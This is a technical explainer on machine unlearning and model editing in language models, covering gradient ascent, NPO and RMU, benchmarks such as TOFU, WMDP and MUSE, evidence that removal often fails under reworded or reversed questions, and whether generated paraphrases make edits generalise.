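# Synthetic Data Augmentation for Unlearning: Do Generated Examples Make Removal More Robust?

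## What are unlearning and model editing, and what would generated examples add?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain information, without retraining it from scratch. Model editing means changing a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a chosen factual question, without changing its other answers. In both cases, engineers usually train the model a little further on a small set of examples. The change tends to hold for those examples but often fails when someone rephrases the request. Several research groups have tried to fix this by using language models to generate more examples.

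The need for unlearning might arise when a baker looks himself up in a chatbot, finds a diagnosis that a local newspaper once printed, and asks the company to remove it. Deleting the article from the company's files doesn't change the model, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to compute its output) already reflect the article. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives such requests legal force. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, also list copyrighted novels and help with biological weapons among the things a developer may want to remove from a model.

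Model editing can be used to correct an outdated fact, such as when a museum moves across town and a chatbot keeps giving the old address. The developer wants the chatbot to give the new address however a visitor phrases the question (generalisation) and to keep its answers about other museums' addresses unchanged (locality).

Unlearning and model editing overlap. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes model editing as aimed at understanding and manipulating models rather than protecting privacy. But one of the unlearning methods it tests trains the model to answer questions about a person with "I don't know", phrased in any of a hundred ways. This method is meant for unlearning, but it works by editing the model to give a new, uninformative answer.

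The sure way to unlearn is to train a new model on everything except the unwanted texts. For a large language model, that costs far too much to repeat for every request. Where researchers can afford it, on a small model or a small body of text, they call the new model the retrained reference and judge an unlearned model by how closely its behavior matches the reference.

### A forget loss and a retain loss

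Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of the target information, and the retain set holds examples of what the model should keep. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, write the common objective as a single minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)]$$

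Here θ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and 𝔼 for an average over a set. A loss ℓ is a number that training reduces. The retain loss is often the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, so reducing it keeps the model competent there. Many methods also weight one of the two terms to control the trade-off between forgetting and damage to the model. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

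**Gradient ascent** is the oldest and simplest choice of forget loss. A language model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ to an answer y given a question x. Ordinary training lowers the prediction error, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which makes the right answer more probable. Gradient ascent flips the sign and uses $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ as the forget loss, so each step changes the weights slightly to make the forget-set answer less probable. This is meant to roughly undo the training that taught the model the answer.

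A logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling towards minus infinity as the answer's probability nears zero. The weight updates do not shrink, even long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's performance on other tasks drops quickly to zero and its output turns to gibberish.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their repair. It starts from a standard way of training chatbots, direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. NPO treats each forget-set answer as the dispreferred half of a pair and drops the preferred half. That leaves

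$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$$

where r is the answer's present probability divided by its probability before unlearning began, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the first step the model has not yet changed, so r and W both equal 1, and NPO does exactly what gradient ascent does. As an answer becomes less probable, W shrinks, so training shifts toward examples whose answers are still probable. This shift is slow at common settings. *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), uses a β of 0.1. At that value, W is still about 0.18 after the probability of an answer has fallen by a factor of ten billion. A twenty-word answer reaches that point once the probability of each word has dropped to about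 a third of what it was.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simplified classifier, the weights drift from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. But in the experiments of *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), NPO removed the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent did.

The retain loss also affects forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 alongside NPO, the unlearned model came to resemble the retrained reference more closely on the forget set. Raising the weight further to 5 made the match worse. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the particular fact, so the model answers fluently but wrongly, roughly as a model that never saw the fact would.

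**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities alone and works inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and hands them to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the whole objective in one line:

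$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\|^2$$

The engineer tunes the choice of target layer, whose activations are h, and draws a random direction u once, before training. Training pulls the activations on forget-set text towards u, scaled to length c. On retain-set text, it penalises any departure from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, weighted by α. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the training signal flows back from the target layer and changes only a chosen group of layers.

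The layers above the target then receive what is effectively noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Dang and colleagues show that this makes the model less confident about each next word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that if the activations are already longer than c, the forget loss fails to converge, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant sets c according to the length of the activations it has to move.

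### The sentence and the information in it

All three methods take the forget set as given. They average a loss over certain strings of text, and nothing in the formulas refers to a fact. But the baker asked the company to remove his diagnosis, not just to make one newspaper sentence improbable. Maini and colleagues worry that an algorithm may change the model's output only for queries close to a particular one, and so give a false impression of unlearning.

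Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, give this gap a formal shape. The *real* forget set consists of texts that occur in the training data. The *ideal* forget set adds everything outside the training data that carries the same information, including paraphrases and logical entailments:

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\}$$

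D is the training data and ~ means "says the same as". Nobody can write out the ideal set in full, so generated examples are an attempt to sample from it.

They also distinguish two kinds of request. Instance-level forgetting targets specific statements, such as a clinical record, and its real forget set contains only the training texts identical to those statements. Domain-level forgetting targets a whole subject, such as biosecurity or the world of Harry Potter, and its real forget set contains every training text on that subject. A list of statements can be complete, but for a subject, someone first has to decide what belongs to it and then find or write text that covers it.

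Read literally, the instance-level definition excludes some texts it is plainly meant to cover. Suppose a second newspaper reported the baker's diagnosis in different words and the training data contains both articles. The second article is not in the real set, because it is not identical to the target statement, and it is not among the additions, because it occurs in the training data. This matters because Xu and colleagues keep retraining without the real set as the most feasible reference, and a model retrained that way would have read the second article and could still name the illness. When many documents repeat a fact, making a model behave as if it had never seen particular texts is a different goal from making it not give the information, and generated examples serve the second goal.

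### Kinds of generated examples

Here is an invented fact: *In 2014 doctors at the Ravnsholt clinic diagnosed the baker Tomas Verlind with epilepsy.* A language model could produce the following from it.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Tomas Verlind, who bakes for a living, learned at Ravnsholt in 2014 that he had epilepsy." |
| Translation | "2014 stellten Ärzte der Klinik Ravnsholt beim Bäcker Tomas Verlind Epilepsie fest." |
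| Related fact | "Verlind gave up driving in 2014 because of his seizures." |
| Whole synthetic text | A three-page profile of Verlind: his apprenticeship, the bakery, the diagnosis, the treatment |
| Example of what to keep | "Verlind's bakery opens at six." "Epilepsy causes recurrent seizures." |

Paraphrases are the easiest examples to generate. For instance-level requests, Xu and colleagues use the model undergoing unlearning to rewrite each target statement from a different perspective or in a different style while preserving its meaning, and they report better forgetting with the rewritten sets. Whole synthetic texts suit domain-level requests. Zhu and colleagues give a language model only the name of a subject and have it write textbook chapters about it. Examples of what to keep go into the retain set. The most useful ones are probably closely related to the target, since a retain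 set of random encyclopedia articles does little to preserve the model's knowledge of Verlind's opening hours.

Generated examples could make removal more robust because a single sentence leaves many ways to lower the forget loss, including suppressing that exact wording. Twenty sentences with different vocabulary and word order share little except the fact, so a change to the weights that lowers the loss on all of them is more likely to affect the fact itself. The same argument applies to editing, where the model would be trained to give the new address in response to twenty phrasings of the museum question. This is a reason to expect an effect, but it does not prove one, because a model with billions of weights could also learn to suppress the twenty strings separately.

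Researchers used generated data for unlearning before they applied unlearning to language models. Much of the early research dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, by Tarun and colleagues, made an image classifier forget a whole class by using generated noise in place of that class's images. The noise only had to raise the classifier's error on the class, whereas generated text about Verlind has to state the fact correctly.

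### Three benchmarks

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 20 pairs for each author from a list of attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can make a retrained reference with little compute by training the same starting model only on the authors to be kept.

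The benchmark's main score, forget quality, statistically compares the unlearned model with the reference model. For each forget-set question, it takes the probability of several false answers relative to that of a paraphrase of the true answer. For example, one training answer has Carmen Montenegro writing "predominantly" in historical fiction, and its paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction". A test then compares the distributions of these ratios for the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 means that it found no significant difference. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried reached that threshold without severely damaging the model, even for 2 authors; NPO later did. Only the answers are paraphrased, so a good score doesn't show how the model responds to reworded questions. Maini and colleagues call their task entity-level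 because everything about an author has to be removed, while Xu and colleagues use it as their instance-level case because the target is a finite list of statements.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for knowledge that could help an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had experts write roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, they chose questions about neighbours, precursors or components of the dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so an unlearned model should score about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, while its score on general tests should stay the same. The forget sets are papers from the biomedical database PubMed and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, which the experts collected and filtered.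 The unlearning method does not see the test questions, so any success on WMDP already requires generalising from these documents to exam questions. The benchmark has no retrained reference, because nobody will retrain a general-purpose model without biology papers just to provide one.

The third is the Harry Potter task in MUSE. Shi and colleagues use the novels, about 1.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), as the forget set and articles from a fan wiki as the retain set. That is a hard pairing, since the wiki describes the same characters and spells. They score an unlearned model on six criteria:

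- it does not reproduce passages word for word;
- it cannot answer questions about the books;
- nobody can detect that the books were in its training data;
- it still performs well on the retain set;
- the method copes with large forget sets;
- the method copes with one request after another.

The detection criterion flags methods that suppress the text too strongly as well as those that suppress it too little. If a model assigns a passage from the novels a far lower probability than a comparable text it was never trained on, the gap reveals that someone has tampered with the model.

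### What "robust" can mean

Researchers call a removal robust in several senses, and a method can succeed in one but fail in another. Suppose a developer has unlearned Verlind's diagnosis with the original newspaper sentence as the forget set. Robustness to new wordings means that "What did the Ravnsholt doctors tell the baker?" gets no better answer than the original question. Robustness across related facts means that asking why Verlind stopped driving doesn't reveal the diagnosis. Similarly, after an edit changes the museum's address, the model should also name a different nearest tram stop. Robustness across languages means that the question doesn't reveal the diagnosis in German or Swahili any more than it does in English.

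Papers on hazardous knowledge often use "robust" to mean resistant to adversarial prompts, which an attacker has tuned to force the model to answer. Dang and colleagues found that RMU resists these attacks well, and they argue that it makes better prompts harder for the attacker to find.

Unlearning is robust to further training if the removed knowledge stays removed when the model is trained again. This matters because developers keep adjusting their models, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. An unlearned model may fail every question about Verlind in every language and still start naming his illness again after some training on other data, an effect called relearning. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) note in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that targeted relearning can often recover hazardous knowledge after unlearning, and that a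 substantial amount of the information may have stayed in the weights.

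## How far does removal carry over when no examples are added?

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, removal doesn't carry over very far without added examples, though the shortfall varies with the method and with how the questions differ from the training examples. A model that no longer gives Stephen King's birth year when asked may still pick 1947 from a list. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, call this form-dependent bias, meaning that an unlearning method's success depends on the form of its training examples and often doesn't extend to other expressions of the same knowledge.

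### One fact in four formats

Ye and colleagues describe two patterns of failure. In cross-task transfer failure, removal weakens as the question format becomes less like the training format, so a model trained to refuse questions may still supply the removed fact in a fill-in-the-blank prompt. In unseen-token generalisation failure, the model can give the answer in tokens that training never suppressed. For example, training may have made "1947" improbable in texts about King, but the model can still answer a multiple-choice question where 1947 is option A, because it only needs to produce "A".

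To measure both patterns, they built a benchmark called ORT around 200 famous people. It tests knowledge of each person with plain questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions that the model must answer letter by letter, since spelling out "author" takes different tokens from writing the word normally. They tried four methods. Gradient ascent and NPO used running text about the person. Rejection tuning trained the model to answer questions with refusals such as "I don't know", and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer.

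The table gives the percentage by which the probability of the right answer fell in Llama 3 8B. The figures in brackets are for the retain set.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Rejection tuning | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
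| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |

Rejection tuning and DPO did worst on multiple choice, the format least like their training data. Gradient ascent and NPO worked about equally well on plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, but lost more than half their effect when the answer was a label or a string of letters.

Rejection tuning cut correct answers to plain questions about its targets by 58 per cent, but it also cut correct answers to retain-set questions by 48 per cent, so most of the apparent forgetting was a general tendency to refuse. Similarly, when NPO was applied to a second model, Mistral 7B, letter-by-letter answers fell by 80 per cent on the forget set and by 72 per cent on the retain set, which Ye and colleagues attribute to general damage.

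The multiple-choice column probably overstates the gap. With four options, a model with no information about King still assigns about a quarter of the probability to the right label, whereas the probability of a free answer can fall almost to zero. Taking a quarter as the minimum, gradient ascent achieved about 31 per cent of the possible reduction and rejection tuning about 9 per cent. Both methods still achieved less than they did on plain questions. The letter-by-letter questions are better evidence because they have no comparable minimum.

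### Why a loss on tokens can spare other wordings

A model's probability for an answer y to a question x is a product over the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term concerns one token after one particular run of text. A loss that lowers "1947" after "Stephen King's year of birth is" contains no term for "A" after a list of options. The second probability falls only if it depends on weights that the training happens to change. To a first approximation, one gradient-ascent step of size η on the pair (x, y) changes the log-probability of another pair (x′, y′) by

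$$-\eta \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x')$$

The dot product is large when the same weight changes would lower the probability of both answers, and close to zero when the two answers depend on different weights. A model's output layer typically has a separate row of weights for each token, and the rows for "1947" and "A" are almost unrelated, so any carry-over has to come from changes to the lower layers, where the model connects King's name with his birth year. The loss doesn't favour changes there over changes closer to the output.

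NPO's updates also get smaller as its weight W shrinks, whether or not the model's behavior on other wordings has changed. If the forget set included paraphrases, the part their gradients share would build up over training.

### Reworded, reversed and indirect questions

While ORT changes the format of the question, *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) keeps to ordinary questions and changes their wording or content. Its benchmark, UGBench, compares 13 methods with a retrained reference on TOFU, questions about Harry Potter and a model-editing dataset. If a model has unlearned the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", the tests include a rewording of the question, the same question with another name for Charles, the reversed question of who Prince William's father is, and a question that takes one more step of reasoning, such as the son's birthday.

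They found that unlearned models still assigned a probability of up to 17.48 per cent to a reworded version of the right answer. The maximum came from a method that trains the model to say "I don't know", after it had unlearned two TOFU authors. Only the answer was reworded in this test, and rewording the question too raised the figure only to 17.91 per cent. They don't report this measurement for the retrained reference, so it is hard to say how much of the 17 per cent is leftover knowledge. TOFU answers repeat many words from the question, and on reworded questions even the retrained reference gave the standard answers a length-adjusted probability of about 15 per cent.

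Wang and colleagues' other TOFU results are weaker evidence of form-dependence than the paper's summary suggests. After NPO on ten authors, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer a probability of 84 per cent on the trained questions and 61 per cent on reworded ones. A baseline that only added an instruction to the prompt scored 90 and 64. NPO had removed very little, and what it did remove carried over roughly in proportion. They had adjusted the learning rates so that every method kept a comparable level of general ability, which may explain the weak removal. With only two authors to forget and no added paraphrases, gradient ascent lowered the figure for reworded questions to 29 per cent, about three quarters of the way from the prompt-only baseline (69) to the retrained reference (15).

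The failures on related questions are much larger. On questions that need one more step of reasoning, the model still gave the right answer 93 per cent of the time after NPO, compared with 19 per cent for the retrained reference. The figures were 83 and 17 per cent on questions that used another name for the subject, and 69 and 17 per cent on reversed questions.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found an even sharper contrast. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster using only direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. They counted a fact as known if the model correctly answered any of several variants of a question. After NPO, the model still knew 16 per cent of the facts when asked directly, but 92 per cent when asked the reverse, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds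 after liftoff. For RMU the figures were 4 and 100 per cent.

A reversed question is a somewhat easy test, because it supplies the fact and asks only for the topic. Anyone who has heard of Challenger could guess which shuttle broke apart. Correct answers to indirect questions are harder to dismiss as guesses, because these questions leave out the topic's name and ask for a specific fact, such as how many seconds into its flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Adding indirect questions to the direct ones raised the share of known facts from 4 to 80 per cent for RMU, but only from 16 to 28 per cent for NPO.

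Some methods removed the facts more thoroughly. JensUn, which trains the model towards a refusal while matching the original model's output on the retain set, left only 12 per cent of the facts recoverable by any of the questions. Gradient ascent with a retain loss left 16 per cent, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score from 86 to 64. Both methods also wiped out the model's answers to questions about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster.

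### Changing the method instead of the data

Ye et al. and Wang et al. each responded with a new method, without changing the forget set's wording. Both methods work through the subject's name, on the reasoning that the name stays the same however someone phrases the question.

Ye and colleagues call theirs Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR). It makes the model treat one person as another, in three steps:

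1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the activations at the end of the name, inside one layer's feed-forward block. This gives a signature for King, $k_f$.
2. Do much the same for a replacement such as Donald Trump, and calculate what the block would have to output to turn King's representation into Trump's: $v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$. Here $v_f$ is the block's present output for King, and $h_f$ and $h_t$ are the layer's activations for King and Trump.
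3. Change one weight matrix so that $k_f$ produces $v_r$, restricting the change to directions that activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries hardly use.

ROCR's change takes 21 seconds and involves no training. On Llama, it reduced correct answers by 71 per cent on plain questions, 60 per cent on fill-in-the-blank questions, 24 per cent on multiple choice and 29 per cent letter by letter, with no fall above 8 per cent on the retain set. It beat all four older methods in every format, though its effect still depended heavily on the format. It is also imprecise for a request like Tomas Verlind's. When asked for King's first novel, the altered model named *The Art of the Deal*. ROCR would replace the baker's apprenticeship and bakery along with his diagnosis, and attribute somebody else's life to him.

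Wang and colleagues call their method PerMU. It adds random noise to the subject's name before the model processes the question, so that the model can no longer tell who the question is about and falls back on words that merely fit the grammar. Training then moves the model's output towards

$$p(y|x') - C\,p(y|x)$$

where x is the original question, x′ is the noisy version and C is a small constant, 0.1 in their experiments. This lowers every word that becomes likely only when the model recognises the subject, including words from answers that nobody wrote into the forget set. In the test with ten TOFU authors, it cut the probability of the right answer on reworded questions to 30 per cent, about half of NPO's figure but still well above the 12 per cent of the retrained reference.

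But different wordings of a fact don't always use the same name for its subject. When Wang and colleagues used another name, PerMU left the right answer at 80 per cent, hardly better than NPO's 83. On questions that needed one more step of reasoning, PerMU's figure was 70 per cent, compared with 19 for the reference.

The PerMU paper presents its method as a way to avoid collecting paraphrases, because constructing all possible versions of the questions and answers would be "labor-intensive and impractical". Constructing all of them would be, but a sample is easy to produce. For the paper's own Harry Potter tests, GPT-4 reworded 200 questions from a one-line prompt. The experiments don't test whether a sample is enough.

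### Two sets of questions about the same scientific claim

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested carry-over more directly. They extracted claims from papers in Dolma, a public text collection used to train the OLMo models, and had GPT-5 write eight questions per claim: two multiple-choice, two true-or-false, two fill-in-the-blank, and two that give an assertion and a reason and ask whether each is true and whether the reason explains the assertion. They kept the questions that OLMo 3 7B could answer and divided them into two sets. If training on the first set removes a claim, the model should also fail the questions about that claim in the second set.

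Removal mostly didn't carry over. On 170 computer-science claims, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on a retain set) reduced exact answers from 94 to 58 per cent on the trained set, but only from 89 to 88 per cent on the other set. The table gives the error rates after unlearning in per cent, which differ greatly by format. The NPO version used here also had a retain loss.

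| Format | Gradient difference, trained set | Gradient difference, other set | NPO, trained set | NPO, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| True or false | 67.3 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 1.0 |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 27.6 |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 8.8 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress surface patterns and leave the claim in place. The true-or-false row, which looks like the strongest support for this, may have a simpler explanation. A model with no knowledge of the claims would guess and get about half of these questions wrong, so an error rate of 67 per cent suggests that the model learned to give the wrong answer. In the paper's printed examples, the first true-or-false item states the claim correctly and the second contradicts it. If the two sets follow that order, a model that had learned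 to answer "False" would do badly on the first set and perfectly on the second. The fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice items are fairer tests. On these, gradient difference shows a clear gap between the sets, while NPO shows almost none, with more errors on untrained blanks than on trained ones.

Other results in the same paper point to some carry-over. Paul and colleagues made 240 versions of ten multiple-choice questions by putting the options in every possible order. After unlearning, the model answered 114 versions correctly, down from 227. Reordering the options changes the correct letter, so the method had not just suppressed particular letters. On 50 open-ended questions, the model's average prediction error on the right answer rose from 1.39 to 2.59. Carry-over also seemed to depend on how widely known a claim was. Papers whose claims the model failed on both sets tended to have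 fewer citations, and other texts probably repeat those claims less often.

Llama 3 8B behaved differently. When Paul and colleagues applied NPO with a retain loss to medical claims, exact answers fell from 72 to 27 per cent on the trained set and from 56 to 15 per cent on the other set. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 65 to 47, so at least part of this wider forgetting may be general damage to the model.

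### Hidden or partly removed?

In all these results, the information may be hidden, so that it is still in the weights but certain questions no longer elicit it, or it may be partly removed, so that every way of eliciting it recovers less than before. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes both behavioural suppression and weakened internal representation from true forgetting, in which the model matches a retrained reference.

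If a model answers correctly when a question is reworded, it still holds at least some of the information. This happens with many of the Challenger facts after RMU. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence of removal, because another wording might succeed. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan et al., 2026) defines what remains in a model as the best result that any recovery procedure in a given family can achieve. Nobody can try every procedure, so a claim of complete removal covers only those that someone has tried.

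Researchers can also look inside the model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved that a model can in principle retain an answer without revealing it in its output. A model's last layer gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, which stay the same if every score rises by the same amount. If the answer shifts the activations in a direction that raises all scores equally, it is present in the model but invisible in the output. The proof doesn't show that training produces such a direction.

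To test real unlearned models, they trained a small decoder at each layer to produce forget-set answers from the activations, using 80 per cent of the questions for training and the rest for testing. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party in a news story, but the decoder at a late layer produced the correct year, 2005. On WMDP's biology questions, several methods scored almost zero at the output, but the decoders still recovered substantial content. They recovered more from models unlearned with RMU than from those unlearned with the other methods, although RMU had done well against simpler probes (small classifiers trained on the activations).

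*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about RMU and NPO. It counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing any weights, and as erased otherwise. By that criterion, it classifies both methods as erasure, and its reading of the activations fell to the level of items the model had never known. It acknowledges that light further training can restore some of the knowledge.

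This disagreement is partly about definitions, since a decoder trained on forget-set answers may extract information that no prompt can. But the conclusion also depends on which prompts someone tries. The indirect questions about Challenger are ordinary prompts, and they recovered most of the facts after RMU, which would count as concealment under the same criterion.

Probes can also mislead, because a decoder trained on other answers about the same invented author may produce a plausible genre or birthplace without decoding either from the activations. Further training can mislead in a similar way. When Reisizadeh and colleagues trained an NPO-unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, its score for reproducing news articles rose from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. That score covered the whole forget set, including the texts used in the further training,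 so some of the rise may come from those texts.

A fairer test would train the decoder, or the model itself, on some of the facts and test it only on others, then do the same with a reference model retrained without any of them. If more of the held-out facts can be recovered from the unlearned model than from the reference, the difference is information that unlearning did not remove.

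## Do generated paraphrases help a model edit hold under new wordings?

Generated paraphrases usually help an edit hold under new wordings, and evidence for this dates back to 2021. They do much less to protect the model's other answers. They seem to help less than more varied text does on indirect questions about the edited fact.

### Training an editor on paraphrases

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, built a second neural network, KnowledgeEditor, to edit the first. It takes a question, the model's present answer and the desired answer, and outputs a change to the model's weights. They trained it on this objective:

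$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat{x} \in P^x} L(\theta'; \hat{x}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta, \theta') \le m$$

Here φ stands for the editor's weights, θ and θ′ for the model's weights before and after the edit, and a for the desired answer. L is the prediction error, and $P^x$ contains the question x and its paraphrases. C measures how much the edit changes the model's output probabilities on other questions, and m is the largest value of C that training allows. Comparing this editor with one trained with only x in $P^x$ isolates the effect of the paraphrases.

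The paraphrases came from back-translation, in which a machine translates a question into another language and back, usually changing some of the words. They were used only to train the editor. When the editor later edits a new fact, it receives a single wording and has to produce a weight change that also works for other wordings. Training on paraphrases therefore gives it a general ability that it can apply to facts nobody has paraphrased.

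With paraphrases, the share of reworded inputs that followed the edit rose from 82.7 to 95.3 per cent for a small fact-checking model and from 86.5 to 91.2 per cent for a question-answering model. The paper reports these gains as improvements of more than 70 and more than 30 per cent, which match the relative reductions in error rate. Locality hardly changed, as the edited models kept between 98 and 99 per cent of their original answers to other questions with or without paraphrases.

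Those test paraphrases also came from back-translation, so the editor may partly have learned the quirks of machine translation. The question-answering dataset helps test this because it includes paraphrases written by people. On these, training with generated paraphrases raised the score from 92.1 to 94.5 per cent. This gain is about half as large in percentage points as the gain on the back-translated paraphrases, but it removes a similar share of the errors.

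De Cao and colleagues were surprised that the edited models did better on human paraphrases than on generated ones. They suggest that generated paraphrases are sometimes disfluent or differ in meaning from the original. Suppose back-translation turns "Where did the museum move?" into "When did the museum move?" Testing on the new question would make a good edit look like a failure, and training on it would teach the editor to give an address when someone asks for a date.

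The comparison with ordinary further training shows why generalisation and locality have to be judged together. On the fact-checking task, training only the model's first layer changed the answer for every edited claim, but for only 42 per cent of paraphrases. Training all the layers raised this to 96 per cent, slightly above the editor's score, but the model kept only 87 per cent of its other answers.

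### Ten thousand edits by ordinary training

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, asked whether ordinary further training could match specialised editing methods if it had a better loss and better data. Their main experiments used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and two datasets of 10,000 edits each. The model is trained to give true answers to factual questions in ZsRE, and to accept false statements that it seldom preferred to the truth before editing in CounterFact, such as that Nintendo makes the text editor TextEdit.

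Each edit consists of a prompt π, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and an answer o, such as "English". Ordinary training lowers the prediction error on the whole sentence. Gangadhar and Stratos counted only the error on the answer:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(\pi, o) \in E \cup P \cup R} \log p_\theta(o \mid \pi)$$

E is the set of edits, P the paraphrases and R a set of unrelated facts. The loss excludes the prompt, so training is no longer directed at making sentences about Danielle Darrieux more probable. Each edit had 15 generated paraphrases and 20 unrelated facts drawn from the dataset's training portion, for a total of 36 items per edit and 360,000 overall. Training took two to two and a half hours on eight GPUs.

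The table shows the CounterFact results in per cent. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and generalisation is the same test on a paraphrase of the prompt. Locality tests whether the old answer remains more probable for a neighbouring subject. For example, Apple should still be the more probable answer for the maker of the Macintosh File System. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these three measures, so it is low if any one of them is low.

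| Version | Edited prompt | Generalisation | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| Answer only, with paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| Answer only, with paraphrases and unrelated facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT, a specialised editor | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

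Paraphrases raised generalisation by 30 points but locality by only 3. With locality at 38, the combined score could not have passed 65 even if the other two scores had been perfect. Adding the unrelated facts nearly doubled locality, and plain training then matched MEMIT, though the edited model's text was much less fluent.

But each "paraphrase" here is the original prompt, unchanged, with text generated by the unedited model placed in front of it. The paper's example is "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The experiment therefore tests whether training with different preceding text makes an edit hold better, not whether training on some rewordings helps with others.

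Some of the 30-point gain from random openings probably comes from learning to ignore an irrelevant opening. CounterFact's test paraphrases also usually begin with an unrelated sentence, followed by a real rewording. A model that has learned the new answer only for prompts at the very start of a text could fail these items because of the unrelated sentence rather than the rewording.

ZsRE is a better guide because people reworded its questions. When the loss covered only the answer, adding random openings raised generalisation on ZsRE from 91.7 to 98.7 per cent and lowered locality from 32.9 to 29.9. But ordinary training on the whole sentence, without paraphrases, reached 98.9 per cent generalisation. On human rewordings, then, the random openings only made up for the generalisation lost by training on the answer alone.

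### Unrelated facts as a safeguard for locality

When every training example has a new answer as its target, the loss doesn't penalize the model for giving new answers everywhere. If 10,000 edits include several that credit Apple's products to Nintendo, the easiest change to the weights may be one that makes "Nintendo" more probable after any product. Including unrelated facts in the training data, such as "Crate & Barrel was founded in Chicago", raises the loss for such a change.

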